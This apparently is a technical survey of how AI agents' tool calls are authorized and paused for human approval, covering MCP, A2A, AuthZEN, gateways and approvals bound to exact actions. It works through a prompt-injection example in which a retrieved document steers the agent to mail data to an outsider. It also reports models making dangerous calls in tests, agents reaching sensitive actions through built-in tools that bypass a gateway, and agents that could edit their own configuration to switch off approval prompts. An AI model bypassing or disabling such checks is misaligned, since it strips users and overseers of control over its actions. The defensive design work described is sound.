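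MCP's maintainers disagreed from the beginning about whether such hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the hints would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted by default, and lets each client decide how far to rely on them based on how familiar the server is.

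Hints are still useful inside a company that runs its own servers behind a login. Its policy engine can apply a rule such as "no destructive tool without approval" to hundreds of tools that nobody has listed by name. But in March, most clients treated a user's decision to install a server as enough evidence of trust, and none of these clients showed the hints in approval prompts. gyorgy reports in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that many developers had mistaken the hints for a permission system, like Unix file permissions.

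Even accurate hints would not be enough to decide the case of Alice and Bob, because hints describe the tool, and `send_mail` has the same hints whoever receives the message. A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent can use with it.

Proposals to extend the hints have moved slowly. The March post listed five, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in production. An interest group then formed to consider them together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, 2026, puts four proposals on the group's agenda, all of them drafts:

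- checks that a client could make before a call;
- the labels for trust and sensitivity;
- a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces;
- model preferences for tools.

The group is also considering hints that can change with each call, which would be closer to what a policy needs. But it can only make recommendations, and any change to the specification must go through MCP's regular proposal process.

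One question in the March post, whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract, may limit how far these extensions go. The post recommends putting the control in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime if an annotation is useful only when it is true.

### A common question for every engine

A policy engine that serves many tools has to interpret their arguments, because a document's identifier may be called `id` on one server, `path` on another and `document` on a third. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, gives software a uniform way to request a decision from an engine. Each request has a subject (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) defines how to build such a request from an MCP tool call. Its first draft appeared in February.

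Under the profile, the server publishes a mapping together with the tool's description. For `send_summary`, it could look like this:

```json
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{ "type": "'user'", "id": "token.sub" }],
  "resource": [{ "type": "'document'",
                 "id": "params.arguments.document" }],
  "context":  [{ "agent": "token.client_id",
                 "recipient": "params.arguments.recipient" }]
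}
```

Values that begin with `token` come from the caller's access token, and values that begin with `params` come from the call. Words in single quotes are fixed text. The mapping names no action, so the tool's name serves as the action. When the agent calls the tool for Alice, the gateway or server validates the token, fills in the values and sends the engine this request:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "analyst@company.example" },
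  "action":   { "name": "send_summary" },
  "resource": { "type": "document", "id": "summary-7" },
  "context":  { "agent": "https://host.example/client.json",
                "recipient": "alice@partner.example" }
}
```

The engine now has the recipient, which was missing from the "send mail" token, and can apply separate rules to the analyst and the agent. A rule for one agent may also apply to another, because two agents in the same host can share a client ID and would then produce the same `agent` value.

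Some calls need more than one decision. To copy a file, an agent must be able to read the source and write to the destination. The profile turns such a call into two questions, and a refusal on either blocks the call. The profile also blocks the call if the mapping fails or the engine is unreachable, so a failure stops work instead of letting calls through unchecked.

The profile has no "ask" result. The engine returns true or false, and false must produce an error. A company could have the engine refuse a call and report that an approval is missing, so that the host can obtain the approval and repeat the call. Each company would have to build this itself, including a way for the engine to verify the approval.

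The mapping also comes from the MCP server, and a careless developer could leave the recipient out. The engine would receive a valid request about a document, an action and a user, but could not tell Alice from Bob. A gateway can check that a mapping is well formed, but only a person who knows the policy will notice an important omission. Tulshibagwale and Olivier also warn that if no component on a call's path processes the mapping, no AuthZEN check happens, and the call depends on whatever other controls exist, such as token scopes.

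### Sorting calls by their headers

A gateway has to open the body of each call to build an AuthZEN request. Since July, MCP has required the method and tool name in the headers, so the gateway can make a first check without opening the body. A server can also mark individual arguments that the client must copy into their own headers. If the document system marks the `folder` argument of `file_report`, a client filing to `partner-reports` must send `Mcp-Param-Folder: partner-reports`, and the gateway can use that header to refuse reports for any other folder.

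This works only if the headers match the body. A dishonest client could put `read_record` in the header and `send_mail` in the body, and a gateway that reads only headers would let the request through. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers therefore requires a server that processes the body to reject any request in which the two differ. Gateways that enforce rules on copied arguments should also refuse requests that use older versions of the protocol, since servers need not compare headers and body under those versions.

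The proposal also forbids gateways and servers from treating header values as trusted input for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them. If a header names a customer's account, some component still has to check that the user may access that account. A gateway can safely use headers to refuse calls early, but it should not grant access based on headers alone.

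Headers are also a poor place for Alice's address because load balancers and logging systems along the way can read them. The proposal advises developers not to mark personal data for copying into headers, so a gateway that has to distinguish Alice from Bob will need to read the body.

### Where to put the check

The engine that decides on each call and the software that enforces the decision can run in different places. Where they run affects what information the check can use and which calls bypass it.

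| Place | What the check can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The conversation and the calls to all connected servers | Calls from other hosts; what a server does after it receives a call |
| Gateway | Calls from every host that connects through it | The conversation; calls to the host's built-in tools or to servers on the user's machine |
| MCP server | The actual records and their current state | The user's original request; calls to other servers |
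| Engine on a separate machine | Rules and keys that the agent cannot alter | Any information that the enforcing software does not forward; calls that never reach it |

When an argument is only a name, the server can check which object the name refers to, which a gateway with only the text of the call cannot do. A call to share "the latest summary" may refer to one document when the engine decides and another when the tool runs. ZTAC, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, looks up the object before the decision and checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object.

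Checks in the host have the most context, but they run close to the agent. Kodathala (2026) objects in *aiAuthZ* that earlier systems for controlling individual calls enforce their policies in the same process as the agent, or at least in the same trust domain. Someone who gains control of that process also controls its permission prompts. Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, moves the decision to a machine for which the agent holds no credentials.

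Users of aiAuthZ sign each message they send, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message in its session. This lets the gateway identify the user the agent is working for without trusting anything the model has read. The gateway then checks whether that user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments meet the limits on file paths, web addresses, recipients and sizes, and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit. By default, it blocks any tool that the policy does not mention.

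Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios in which someone without authority tried to get the agent to make a dangerous tool call. A model failed a scenario if it made the call in any of five runs. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

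The useful result is that the outcome no longer depended on the model. As Kodathala acknowledges, it is unsurprising that a policy forbidding a tool blocks calls to it. In a second test, on a simulated bank, the policy allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models had carried out a successful attack without the gateway, so in this test the rule reduced useful work without reducing the number of successful attacks. The gateway can only allow or deny a call. An "ask" option could have let the user confirm the new payee.

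Identity checks also help less in the case of Bob than in these scenarios. The agent receives the document with the line about Bob during the analyst's own task, so the call carries the analyst's valid identity and only the rule on recipients can stop it.

A gateway on a separate machine cannot control calls that bypass it. Kodathala connected two agent programs to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never used the gateway. A company can prevent this by disabling those tools, by putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, or by keeping all passwords and keys on the gateway so that the agent cannot log in to other systems without it.

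### Why messages between agents are harder to judge

All these checks start with the name of a tool, but the report agent doesn't give one when it sends its draft for review over A2A. AGNTCY points out that neither an A2A Message nor a Task has a field for the requested operation. An agent lists its skills and the scopes each one requires on its Agent Card, but the caller does not state which skill it wants, so the receiving agent works this out from the content of the message.

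Suppose one agent sends another the message "Please check this draft and fix what you can." The reviewing agent might return comments, or it might overwrite the stored document. A policy engine between the two agents can check the message's sender and recipient. To judge the operation, it would have to interpret the message, and the reviewing agent might interpret it differently. The first enforceable check on the operation comes when the reviewing agent calls a named tool on an MCP server.

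AGNTCY checks its own rules when an agent calls a tool, so a rule change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a new token. Its "task-based access control" lets an administrator list the tools an agent may call, set each rule to allow or deny, and mark it as "Needs Approval". Despite the name, the rules attach to the calling agent and apply to all of its tasks. AGNTCY calls this standing authority, and its developers are still designing permissions that end with the task.

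They also propose an extension to A2A that would let the caller declare which skill, actions and resources its request covers. The report agent could declare "review, read only", and the reviewing agent could refuse any work beyond that. The declaration may only narrow what the caller was already allowed to request, since otherwise an agent could gain rights by claiming them. No such extension exists yet, so the company still depends on the reviewing agent's operator.

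### Matching the approval to the stakes

A rule that asks for approval can require anything from a click in a chat window to a confirmation on a separate device. People would spend their day confirming trivial operations if every call required the stronger form, but if no call required it, they could approve a contract as easily as a calendar entry.

Mouzouni divides operations into three tiers, plus a category that the agent may not request at all. In the first tier, the agent acts alone, for example when it reads documents or drafts text. The second requires "soft" approval, which the user gives in the agent's own interface. The third requires "strong" approval with a separate authentication factor, such as a one-time code, through a channel outside the agent's environment that the agent cannot read or write to. An agent's permissions must be a strict subset of its user's, and an operation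 may never need less approval when the agent performs it than when the user does.

In a sample policy for a sales department, the agent may read without approval. Most of its writes require soft approval, but changes to contracts require strong approval and updates to the sales pipeline require none. The agent needs soft approval to send internal messages and strong approval to send external email. Only a person can commit the company to a price. Under this policy, the analyst could approve filing the report with a click, but would have to use a separate channel to confirm the summary for Alice because she works at another firm.

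Mouzouni compared three permission models on five risky actions. A conventional role-based policy blocked four but allowed the fifth, an email containing confidential prices, because sales staff may send email. The tiered policy held that email for strong approval. As Mouzouni notes, these results follow directly from how each policy was set up. They show that tiers can express a distinction that roles alone cannot, but they don't measure how well tiers protect a working company. The prototype has never run in a working company, and it only simulated the separate channel.

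Commercial products may not support the strongest tier. Mouzouni examined the public documentation of Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, and found that all four can involve a person but none meets all three conditions for the channel. Copilot Studio, for instance, can email someone to request information, but the reply returns to the agent's workflow as data that later steps can read.

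PegasusAI Studio, a web platform on which scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations, has a simpler policy in actual use. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, define three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", it makes changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The platform's default is "approve", with these rules:

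- The agent may read logs, events and documentation freely.
- It may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking.
- It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory.
- It must ask before submitting any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

The third rule protects the other three because the home directory contains the agent's own configuration, and an agent that could edit it without asking might switch off its own prompts. This risk matters because Studio relies on the permission mechanisms built into each agent program, the arrangement Kodathala criticizes. The computing cluster's scheduler provides a second safeguard by running every job under the user's identity, so the agent never has access to cluster resources that the user lacks.

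Thareja and colleagues have not moved any type of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that agents can perform it reliably without human correction. To collect this evidence, Studio records what happens after each failed run, including whether the user asked the assistant for help and whether the next run succeeded. It then asks the user whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had no feedback data to evaluate when they described the system, and their case studies do not measure how often an approval prompt prevented a mistake.

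### Choosing a plan that needs less

A prompt or refusal may also mean that the agent has chosen an unnecessarily intrusive plan. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions it needs, but an agent's needs depend on its plan. Before asking for more access, the agent should therefore look for an adequate plan that meets Zhou and Zhang's condition for the report, $A(\pi) \subseteq G$, meaning that the plan needs only the permissions in the agent's current grant.

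A policy engine can help with this search because the AuthZEN profile lets a client consult the engine before making a call. The host could therefore test a plan's calls in advance. The sample policy would allow the reading and filing in the plan that uses only approved records and analyzes them in-house, and it would ask about the mail to Alice. It would refuse the extra records and the upload in the plan that sends a broader dataset to an outside service. The agent could then drop the second plan without asking the analyst for more access.

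When several plans fit the grant, Zhou and Zhang would compare how much access and disclosure each requires, what it costs to run and how much effort it demands of the user. Sometimes no plan is clearly better. One might read sensitive records but keep them in-house, while another reads less data but sends it to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing such plans side by side with their tradeoffs.

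Existing systems differ in how early they account for permissions. MiniScope selects permissions to cover a plan that the agent has already proposed. If the plan is needlessly intrusive, even the smallest set of permissions that covers it will be too large. Prudentia gives the planner the policies and data labels during planning, which is meant to reduce unnecessary approval requests.

An agent may also need access to explore before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing this exploration separately and within limits. For Alice's report, the company could first let the agent see only the titles and dates of the records. Once the agent has a plan, the company could decide which records it may open.

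## How a running task stops and asks for approval

When a policy engine returns "ask", some program has to hold the call, ask a person for approval and then resume the work. A host can do this itself before it sends the call. If the check is in the mail server, or if the agent that needs approval runs in another team's system, the approval request has to reach the user through MCP or A2A.

### A server that answers with a question

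Suppose the company's mail server wants confirmation whenever `send_summary` has a recipient outside the company. The report agent calls the tool with `summary-7` and Alice's address. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server can end the call early with a result like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_send": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
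      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Send summary-7 to alice@partner.example?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "send": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["send"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(protected token)"
}
```

`inputRequests` holds the server's questions, each under a name that the server chose. `requestState` is a token in which the server can store whatever it needs to resume the operation. The client must return the token unchanged and must not try to read it. The host shows the question to the analyst, and the client then sends the original call again under a new request ID, with these parameters:

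```json
{
  "name": "send_summary",
  "arguments": {
    "document": "summary-7",
    "recipient": "alice@partner.example"
  },
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_send": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "send": true }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(protected token)"
}
```

The server checks the token and the answer, sends the mail and returns an ordinary result. If it still lacks something, it can reply with another question.

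Before the July 2026 revision, the server kept the first call open and sent the client a request of its own. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that this worked poorly for large services because either the same server process had to stay alive until the user answered, or the operator had to share the call's state between machines. Now any machine with compatible code and the right keys can finish the call, because the retry includes the information needed.

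Developers have to restructure their code because a function that used to wait midway for the user's reply now starts again from the top on each retry and has to use the token to determine how far it had got. The protocol doesn't limit how many times a server may ask, so Körbächer recommends that servers count the rounds and give up at some point.

Some clients cannot show questions. A server must not send a kind of question that the client has not declared it supports. If the client lacks that support, Körbächer recommends a clean refusal. The mail server would then not send the summary, which is safer than treating the missing prompt as consent.

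### Checking the state token

The token passes through the client, so the server must assume an attacker may have changed it. If its contents affect authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any token that fails the check. Otherwise, a dishonest client could rewrite the token to skip the confirmation.

Model Context Protocol also recommends putting three things inside the protected token and checking each one when it returns:

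- the identity of the user, so that nobody else can use the token;
- a short expiry time;
- an identifier for the original request, such as the method's name and a hash of its important arguments.

The hash matters most for Alice's summary, because without it the server could use the analyst's approval of a message to Alice to send the summary to Bob. If the retry arrives with Bob's address, the hash of the new arguments doesn't match the one in the token, so the server rejects the call.

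These checks do not limit the token to a single use. A client could send the confirmed call twice before the token expires, so the mail server has to keep its own record to avoid sending the message twice.

A valid token also proves only that the server asked the question, not who answered it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, part of the documentation for its Ruby software kit, describes a client that handles the exchange automatically. The host's developer registers a function to answer questions, and the kit calls that function and repeats the request. The function might open a dialog box or return "accept" every time, and the mail server would receive the same answer either way.

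### Forms and web pages

MCP's term for asking the user something during a call is elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes, form and URL.

The question about Alice uses form mode. Form fields can hold only text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list. The client must make clear which server sent the request, let the user review and change the answers before sending them, and offer ways to decline or cancel. A server can set default values, and clients should pre-fill the form with them. This is a bad idea for approvals, because if "yes" is already selected, the analyst can approve just by clicking "Submit".

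Servers must not use forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, because form answers pass through the host. They must request these through URL mode, which Barbettini and Dawson proposed for logins at other companies, payments and other exchanges that the client should not be able to read. The server supplies a web address, and the client shows it in full, asks the user for consent and opens the page so that neither the client nor the model can read its contents or what the user types.

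In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The user may still close it without finishing. The client does not receive the outcome directly, so it repeats the original call, and the server checks the token or its own records to see whether the user has finished. The November 2025 revision had a separate message to signal completion, but the July revision removed it.

The server must also make sure that the user who completes the authorization is the one whose client triggered it. Otherwise, someone could start a request and send the link to a colleague, who might then authorize access for the wrong account. This rule makes URL mode awkward when a manager, rather than the user, has to approve. The server would have to contact the manager through its own system and keep the agent's call waiting.

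### Waiting for someone who is away

With a short-lived token, an analyst who is at their desk can answer in time, but one who is in a meeting may not. For slow operations, a server can use Tasks, an official MCP extension that currently applies only to tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* sets out the exchange:

1. The client's call declares that it supports the extension. The server decides whether to create a task. If it does, it returns a task ID, a status, a lifetime and, optionally, a suggested interval between status checks.
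2. The client asks for the status with `tasks/get`. As long as the server is busy, the status is `working`.
3. When the server needs an answer, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes the question in its next reply.
4. The host shows the question to the user, and the client sends the answer with `tasks/update`.
5. The server resumes work and includes the result in a later reply to `tasks/get`.

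A server must not use the same name for two questions in one task, so a late answer to an old question cannot count as the answer to a new one. Clients should store the task ID on disk so the analyst can restart the host or go home for the night without losing the pending request.

*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes the experimental November 2025 version of Tasks, which was less suited to long waits. When a task needed input, the client had to stop checking its status and hold a connection open to receive and answer the question, which undid the benefit of making the call a task.

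Once a task's lifetime has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. Vaswani's demonstration uses a lifetime of five minutes and an example in the specification uses an hour, so either task could be gone by the time an approver comes out of a two-hour meeting. A server that waits for people should set the lifetime to match their working hours. The protocol also allows the server to extend the lifetime later or set no limit.

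Developers also have to add an access check themselves. Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026) reports that the original proposal required servers to check on every request that the caller may access the task, but the published text omits this rule.

### How a pause climbs a chain of agents

A2A has two states for a paused Task. `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` means the agent needs more information. The reviewing agent might ask which style guide applies, and the client would answer with another Message to the same Task. According to AG2's *Advanced*, the AG2 framework passes such a question to a client-side function, which can ask a local person, and then continues with the reply.

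`TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` means that the agent lacks authority. It may need a token for another system, or a person's approval before a destructive action. An agent that enters this state must normally include a message explaining what it needs.

Suppose the analyst gave the job to a general office assistant, which handed it to the report agent as an A2A Task. The draft contains a revenue figure from record 12. The report agent may read that record, but the reviewing agent, which wants to check the figure, may not. Under the rules of A2A Protocol, the request can then travel as follows:

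1. The reviewing agent asks the records server for record 12, and the server refuses.
2. The reviewing agent moves its Task to "authorization required" and explains that it needs read access to record 12 to check the revenue figure.
3. The report agent has no authority to grant this. It is itself working on a Task for the office assistant, so it moves that Task to the same state and passes on the explanation.
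4. The office assistant works directly for the analyst, and its host shows the request on the analyst's screen.
5. The analyst approves, and the authorization server issues a credential directly to the reviewing agent.
6. The reviewing agent reads the record and finishes the review. It may resume as soon as it has the credential, without waiting for a Message from the report agent.

Because of step 6, the report agent may not notice that work has resumed. It should keep following the Task until it ends.

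AGNTCY points out that this route lets the analyst see the specific action together with the job they originally delegated, and they need both to judge the request. For example, "Read record 12" means little by itself, but it makes sense as part of reviewing a report for Alice.

That depends on the explanation arriving intact, but it is ordinary text, and each agent in the chain writes its own version. The reviewing agent may ask for record 12, for example, and the report agent may pass this on as a request for "access to customer records". A carefully designed host would therefore show the analyst the refused call along with any summary, if the agents pass the call on.

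A2A also doesn't guarantee that the request reaches a person. A client that receives it may contact a human, another agent or a service, or it may satisfy the request itself. If the office assistant holds a broad credential for the records server, its developers could let it grant the access without asking the analyst. That counts as an approval only if the company gave the assistant authority to decide.

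A client may also reply to the paused Task by correcting or rejecting the request, so sometimes nobody needs to approve anything. For example, the report agent could tell the reviewing agent to check the wording but not the figure. The review would be less thorough, but the reviewing agent would need no new access, and the analyst could decide later whether checking the figure is worth the extra permission.

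Sending credentials inside A2A messages could let every agent in a chain read them. In an early version of A2A, the client obtained new credentials and sent them in its next message. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has a gateway policy for A2A version 0.3.0 that still looks for an access token inside the message. Under the current rules, the agent receives credentials outside A2A messages unless both sides have arranged otherwise. If they do put credentials in messages, the specification recommends encrypting them and binding them to the agent that asked.

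### What A2A leaves undefined

The analyst has now given approval, but A2A does not define what that approval covers. It could allow the reviewing agent to read record 12 once, or every day for a month. AGNTCY compared the released text with the working draft in August 2026 and found that the draft explicitly leaves the meaning of an authorization to the agent's developers, the credential's issuer, or an extension of the protocol.

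| Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent can pause a Task to request approval or credentials | Released in version 1.0 |
| An agent in the middle of a chain can pause its own Task and pass the request up | Released in version 1.0 |
| The pause by itself does not authorize any operation | Working draft |
| Nobody may assume that a credential covers later messages in the same Task, unless the developers, the issuer or an extension provide for it | Working draft |
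| What an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it | Undefined; the draft leaves it to others |
| A credential cryptographically tied to one Task | Undefined |

So two companies can both follow version 1.0 and disagree about how long the analyst's approval lasts. One may let it lapse when the Task ends, while the other accepts it until the token expires. If the report agent and the reviewing agent belong to different companies, those companies have to agree on when an approval expires so that both treat it the same way.

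A2A's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), begun in May, could eventually provide a common way for running tasks to request authorization through signed digital credentials. It is experimental, and its developers warn that breaking changes are possible.

### Pauses inside the host

Agent frameworks can stop a tool call before it leaves the host. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model proposes calling that tool, the framework pauses the run and gives the host the pending call with its arguments. The host can save the run, ask the user for approval, record the decision and resume the run.

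LangGraph, a framework in which developers build an agent as a graph of steps, has a function called `interrupt` that saves the agent's state and waits until the host supplies an answer. LangGraph then runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, so a step that sends a message before calling `interrupt` may send it twice.

This kind of pause works with any MCP server, including one that never requests user input. But like any check in the host, it covers only that host's calls.

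Frameworks also support handoffs, in which one agent passes work to another inside the same program. If the reviewing agent ran in that program, the host could hold its request for record 12 like any other call. The host cannot do this when the reviewing agent is reached through A2A.

| Kind of pause | What stops the work | How the answer returns | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The host, before it sends the call | The host resumes the saved run | The run waits until the host resumes or discards it |
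| MCP multi-round-trip request | The server, after it receives the call | The client repeats the call with the answer | The operation does not run, and the token expires if the server set a limit |
| MCP Tasks | The server, during a slow call | The client sends `tasks/update` | The server may delete the task after its lifetime |
| A2A "authorization required" | The agent that is doing the Task | The agent receives a credential, or the client sends a Message | The rules for this state set no deadline |

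### When the answer is no, or never comes

MCP distinguishes three responses to a question. "Accept" means the user submitted the form, "decline" means the user refused, and "cancel" means the user dismissed the question without choosing. A browser page that fails to load also counts as "cancel".

A server can easily misread these responses. In the example above, an analyst who selects "no" and clicks "Submit" produces an "accept" with `send` set to false, so the mail server must check the content as well as the action. It should also treat "cancel" as no approval. It may reasonably ask again later, though doing so after a clear refusal would be annoying.

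The model also has to be told that the user refused. In the Model Context Protocol, tool errors are meant to help the model correct itself and try again with different arguments. If the mail server reports a refusal as an ordinary error, the agent may reword the summary and request approval again, and an analyst who has already said no has to decide again. This is less likely if the result explicitly states that the user refused. The host can also block further calls to that recipient for the rest of the task.

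Withdrawing an approval is harder than declining a request. MCP lets a client cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge that it received the cancellation request, and the work may still finish. A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation succeeds either. An analyst who approves the message to Alice and regrets it a minute later may be too late to stop it. If the analyst instead declines while the server is still waiting for an answer, the server has no approval to act on.

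A company has to decide in advance what happens if the approver doesn't respond. For the summary, the safe rule is to treat no response as a refusal. The agent can still file the report inside the company and leave the summary as a draft for the analyst to find. If the message is urgent, the system can ask a deputy whom the company has authorized to approve releases. Neither protocol specifies a deputy, so the company should do this in its own approval system.

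### A channel the agent cannot write to

Mouzouni's strongest tier of approval requires a separate authentication factor and a channel that the agent cannot read or write. An MCP form does not meet this standard because the answer returns through the host. An approval prompt in an agent framework has the same weakness because the program that runs the agent also records the decision.

URL mode comes closer, because the mail server could send the analyst to its own page, show the summary and Alice's address there, and ask for a code from the analyst's phone. It would send the mail only after its own records show the confirmation. If faulty software in the host answered "accept" to every question, the server would still not send the summary. However, an agent that can operate the analyst's logged-in browser can also reach the page, and then only the code from the phone is outside its control.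 The page also cannot replace the server's normal login and token checks, because the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from using URL mode to authorize their own users.

Sending A2A credentials "out-of-band" keeps them away from the other agents in the chain, but it does not guarantee that approval happens in a separate channel. The analyst may still have given the approval in the office assistant's chat window.

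When an agent calls a tool marked "Needs Approval" in AGNTCY, the system holds the call and sends a notification to a registered device. The notification shows which agent is calling, what it is calling and the name of the tool. These details would tell the analyst that the report agent wants to use `send_summary`, but they don't include the recipient, so a request to write to Bob could look the same as one to write to Alice.

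The device prompt also has a short time limit and covers only one call between two systems. AGNTCY proposes connecting the prompt to A2A, so that a call needing approval would pause the Task and send the request up the chain instead of failing. As of August, its developers had not built that connection.

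## What an approval covers and how long it lasts

An analyst who approves the message to Alice has read a description of the call that the mail server will run. The server can run something other than what the analyst read about if the description is wrong or if the call changes after the analyst answers.

Online banking faced the same problem earlier. European rules from 2018 tie the code that confirms a remote payment to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply this rule to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs.

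### Tying a yes to one operation

For Alice's summary, software outside the agent can do this in four steps:

1. It builds the prompt from the pending call, so the recipient and the document on the screen are the ones the mail server would use. The agent's own description is at most a comment beside them.
2. It shows the prompt where the agent cannot alter it, for example on the analyst's phone.
3. It stores the analyst's yes with a fingerprint of the operation, a short string (a hash) computed from every detail that matters. If any of those details changes, so does the fingerprint.
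4. Just before the message leaves, it computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. It also checks that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used or withdrawn it.

An MCP server does part of this when it puts a hash of the call's arguments in its state token. But the arguments contain only the name `summary-7`, so the hash would still match if the agent rewrote the document after the analyst approved it. The approval therefore needs a hash of the document's contents too:

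```json
{
  "operation": "send_summary",
  "tool_version": "3",
  "document": "summary-7",
  "document_sha256": "(hash of the approved text)",
  "recipient": "alice@partner.example",
  "approver": "analyst@company.example",
  "approval_id": "ap-104",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T17:00:00Z"
}
```

Lecture slides from UT Austin use a similar object for an agent that wants to publish a makeup quiz. The object lists the students, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions. Its preconditions are that no student has attempted the quiz and that the quiz is still unpublished. A useful precondition for the summary would be that Alice has not already received it.

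With this record, later changes have the following effects:

| Change after the analyst's yes | Does the approval still hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent adds Bob's address | No, the fingerprint differs |
| The agent corrects a typo in the summary | No, the document's hash differs |
| The mail server gets to the message at 17:05 | No, the approval has expired |
| The agent sends the same call a second time | No, the first call used up the approval |
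| The analyst withdraws the approval before the message leaves | No, provided the mail server checks for withdrawals |
| The agent rewords its explanation of the call | Yes, the explanation is not part of the operation |
| Alice changes jobs and the company directory lists a new contact | Yes, unless the mail server also checks the directory |

If an approval is tied to a hash of the content, correcting a comma voids it just as changing a price does, because either edit changes the hash. The agent should therefore finish editing before it requests approval.

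The last row needs a check of current facts as well as a comparison of fingerprints. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message that is already queued. A mail server that holds messages overnight should therefore repeat the checks when it releases them.

Both sides must also write the operation in the same standard form before they compute its fingerprint, or a harmless difference in format will void the approval. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which binds approvals to actions in this way, formats decimal numbers as Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would give a different fingerprint in a checker written in another language. This error is safe because it blocks a valid call and doesn't let a changed one through.

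### The same call with a different effect

The effect of a call can change after approval even if the call stays identical. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper on agents that ask for approval, calls this "stale consent". Suppose the analyst approves a message to `partner-team@partner.example` at noon and someone adds Bob to that mailing list at one o'clock. The address and its fingerprint are the same, but the message now reaches Bob. Similarly, the accounts deleted by a call to delete "all inactive accounts" may differ from those that matched when the call was approved.

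The paper's remedy is to have people approve the effect. Its system, EffectGuard, uses a dry run to work out what a risky action would do without doing it. A dry run of the deletion could list the accounts, and the approval could cover only that list. The mailing list is harder to check this way, because the partner firm's server expands it and the company cannot see its members. A stricter rule would allow the summary to go only to individual addresses.

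An exact fingerprint also doesn't show who chose the recipient. If the agent took Bob's address from a retrieved document and the analyst approved the call in a hurry, the fingerprint would simply record the mistake. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents (2026)* proposes a gate that requires separate authorizations for the call, its protected fields and its effects, all referring to the same action. Approving the call would then not be enough if nobody with authority had chosen the recipient.

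### Building the prompt from the real action

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the property behind these steps the name "consent integrity" and defines it by four conditions:

- A trusted program outside the agent produces the display from the action itself.
- The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether the action destroys anything.
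- The agent can neither draw over the display nor answer it.
- No other action can run under the same consent.

The second condition is hard to meet for coding agents, which Weng studied, because one command can start a program whose effects no checker can fully predict. Weng therefore aims for a weaker guarantee. If the checker cannot classify an action, the prompt labels it "uninspectable" rather than presenting it as safe.

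Weng tested a prototype on two public collections of commands. The prototype allowed 10.0% of the first collection's 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs without a prompt, all through programs on its list of trusted tools. It labeled 87.0% of the second collection's 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on the list. A longer list would cause fewer needless prompts but let more misuse through. Weng did not build the parts that would stop an agent from bypassing the checker or tampering with the display, so these results cover only the analysis of commands.

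Office tools can avoid much of this difficulty. A call to `send_summary` has only a document and a recipient, and an approval prompt can show both in full.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that operate a web browser. A button's label may not match what the button does, so the software reads the form behind it. Before the agent submits anything, the software shows the destination, recipient, amount and any file to upload on a card in the browser's own interface, which the web page cannot alter. "Deny" is the default choice. The card includes a warning if the user's instruction did not mention the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information. Just before the browser sends the form, the software reads the recipient and amount again and stops the submission if either has changed.

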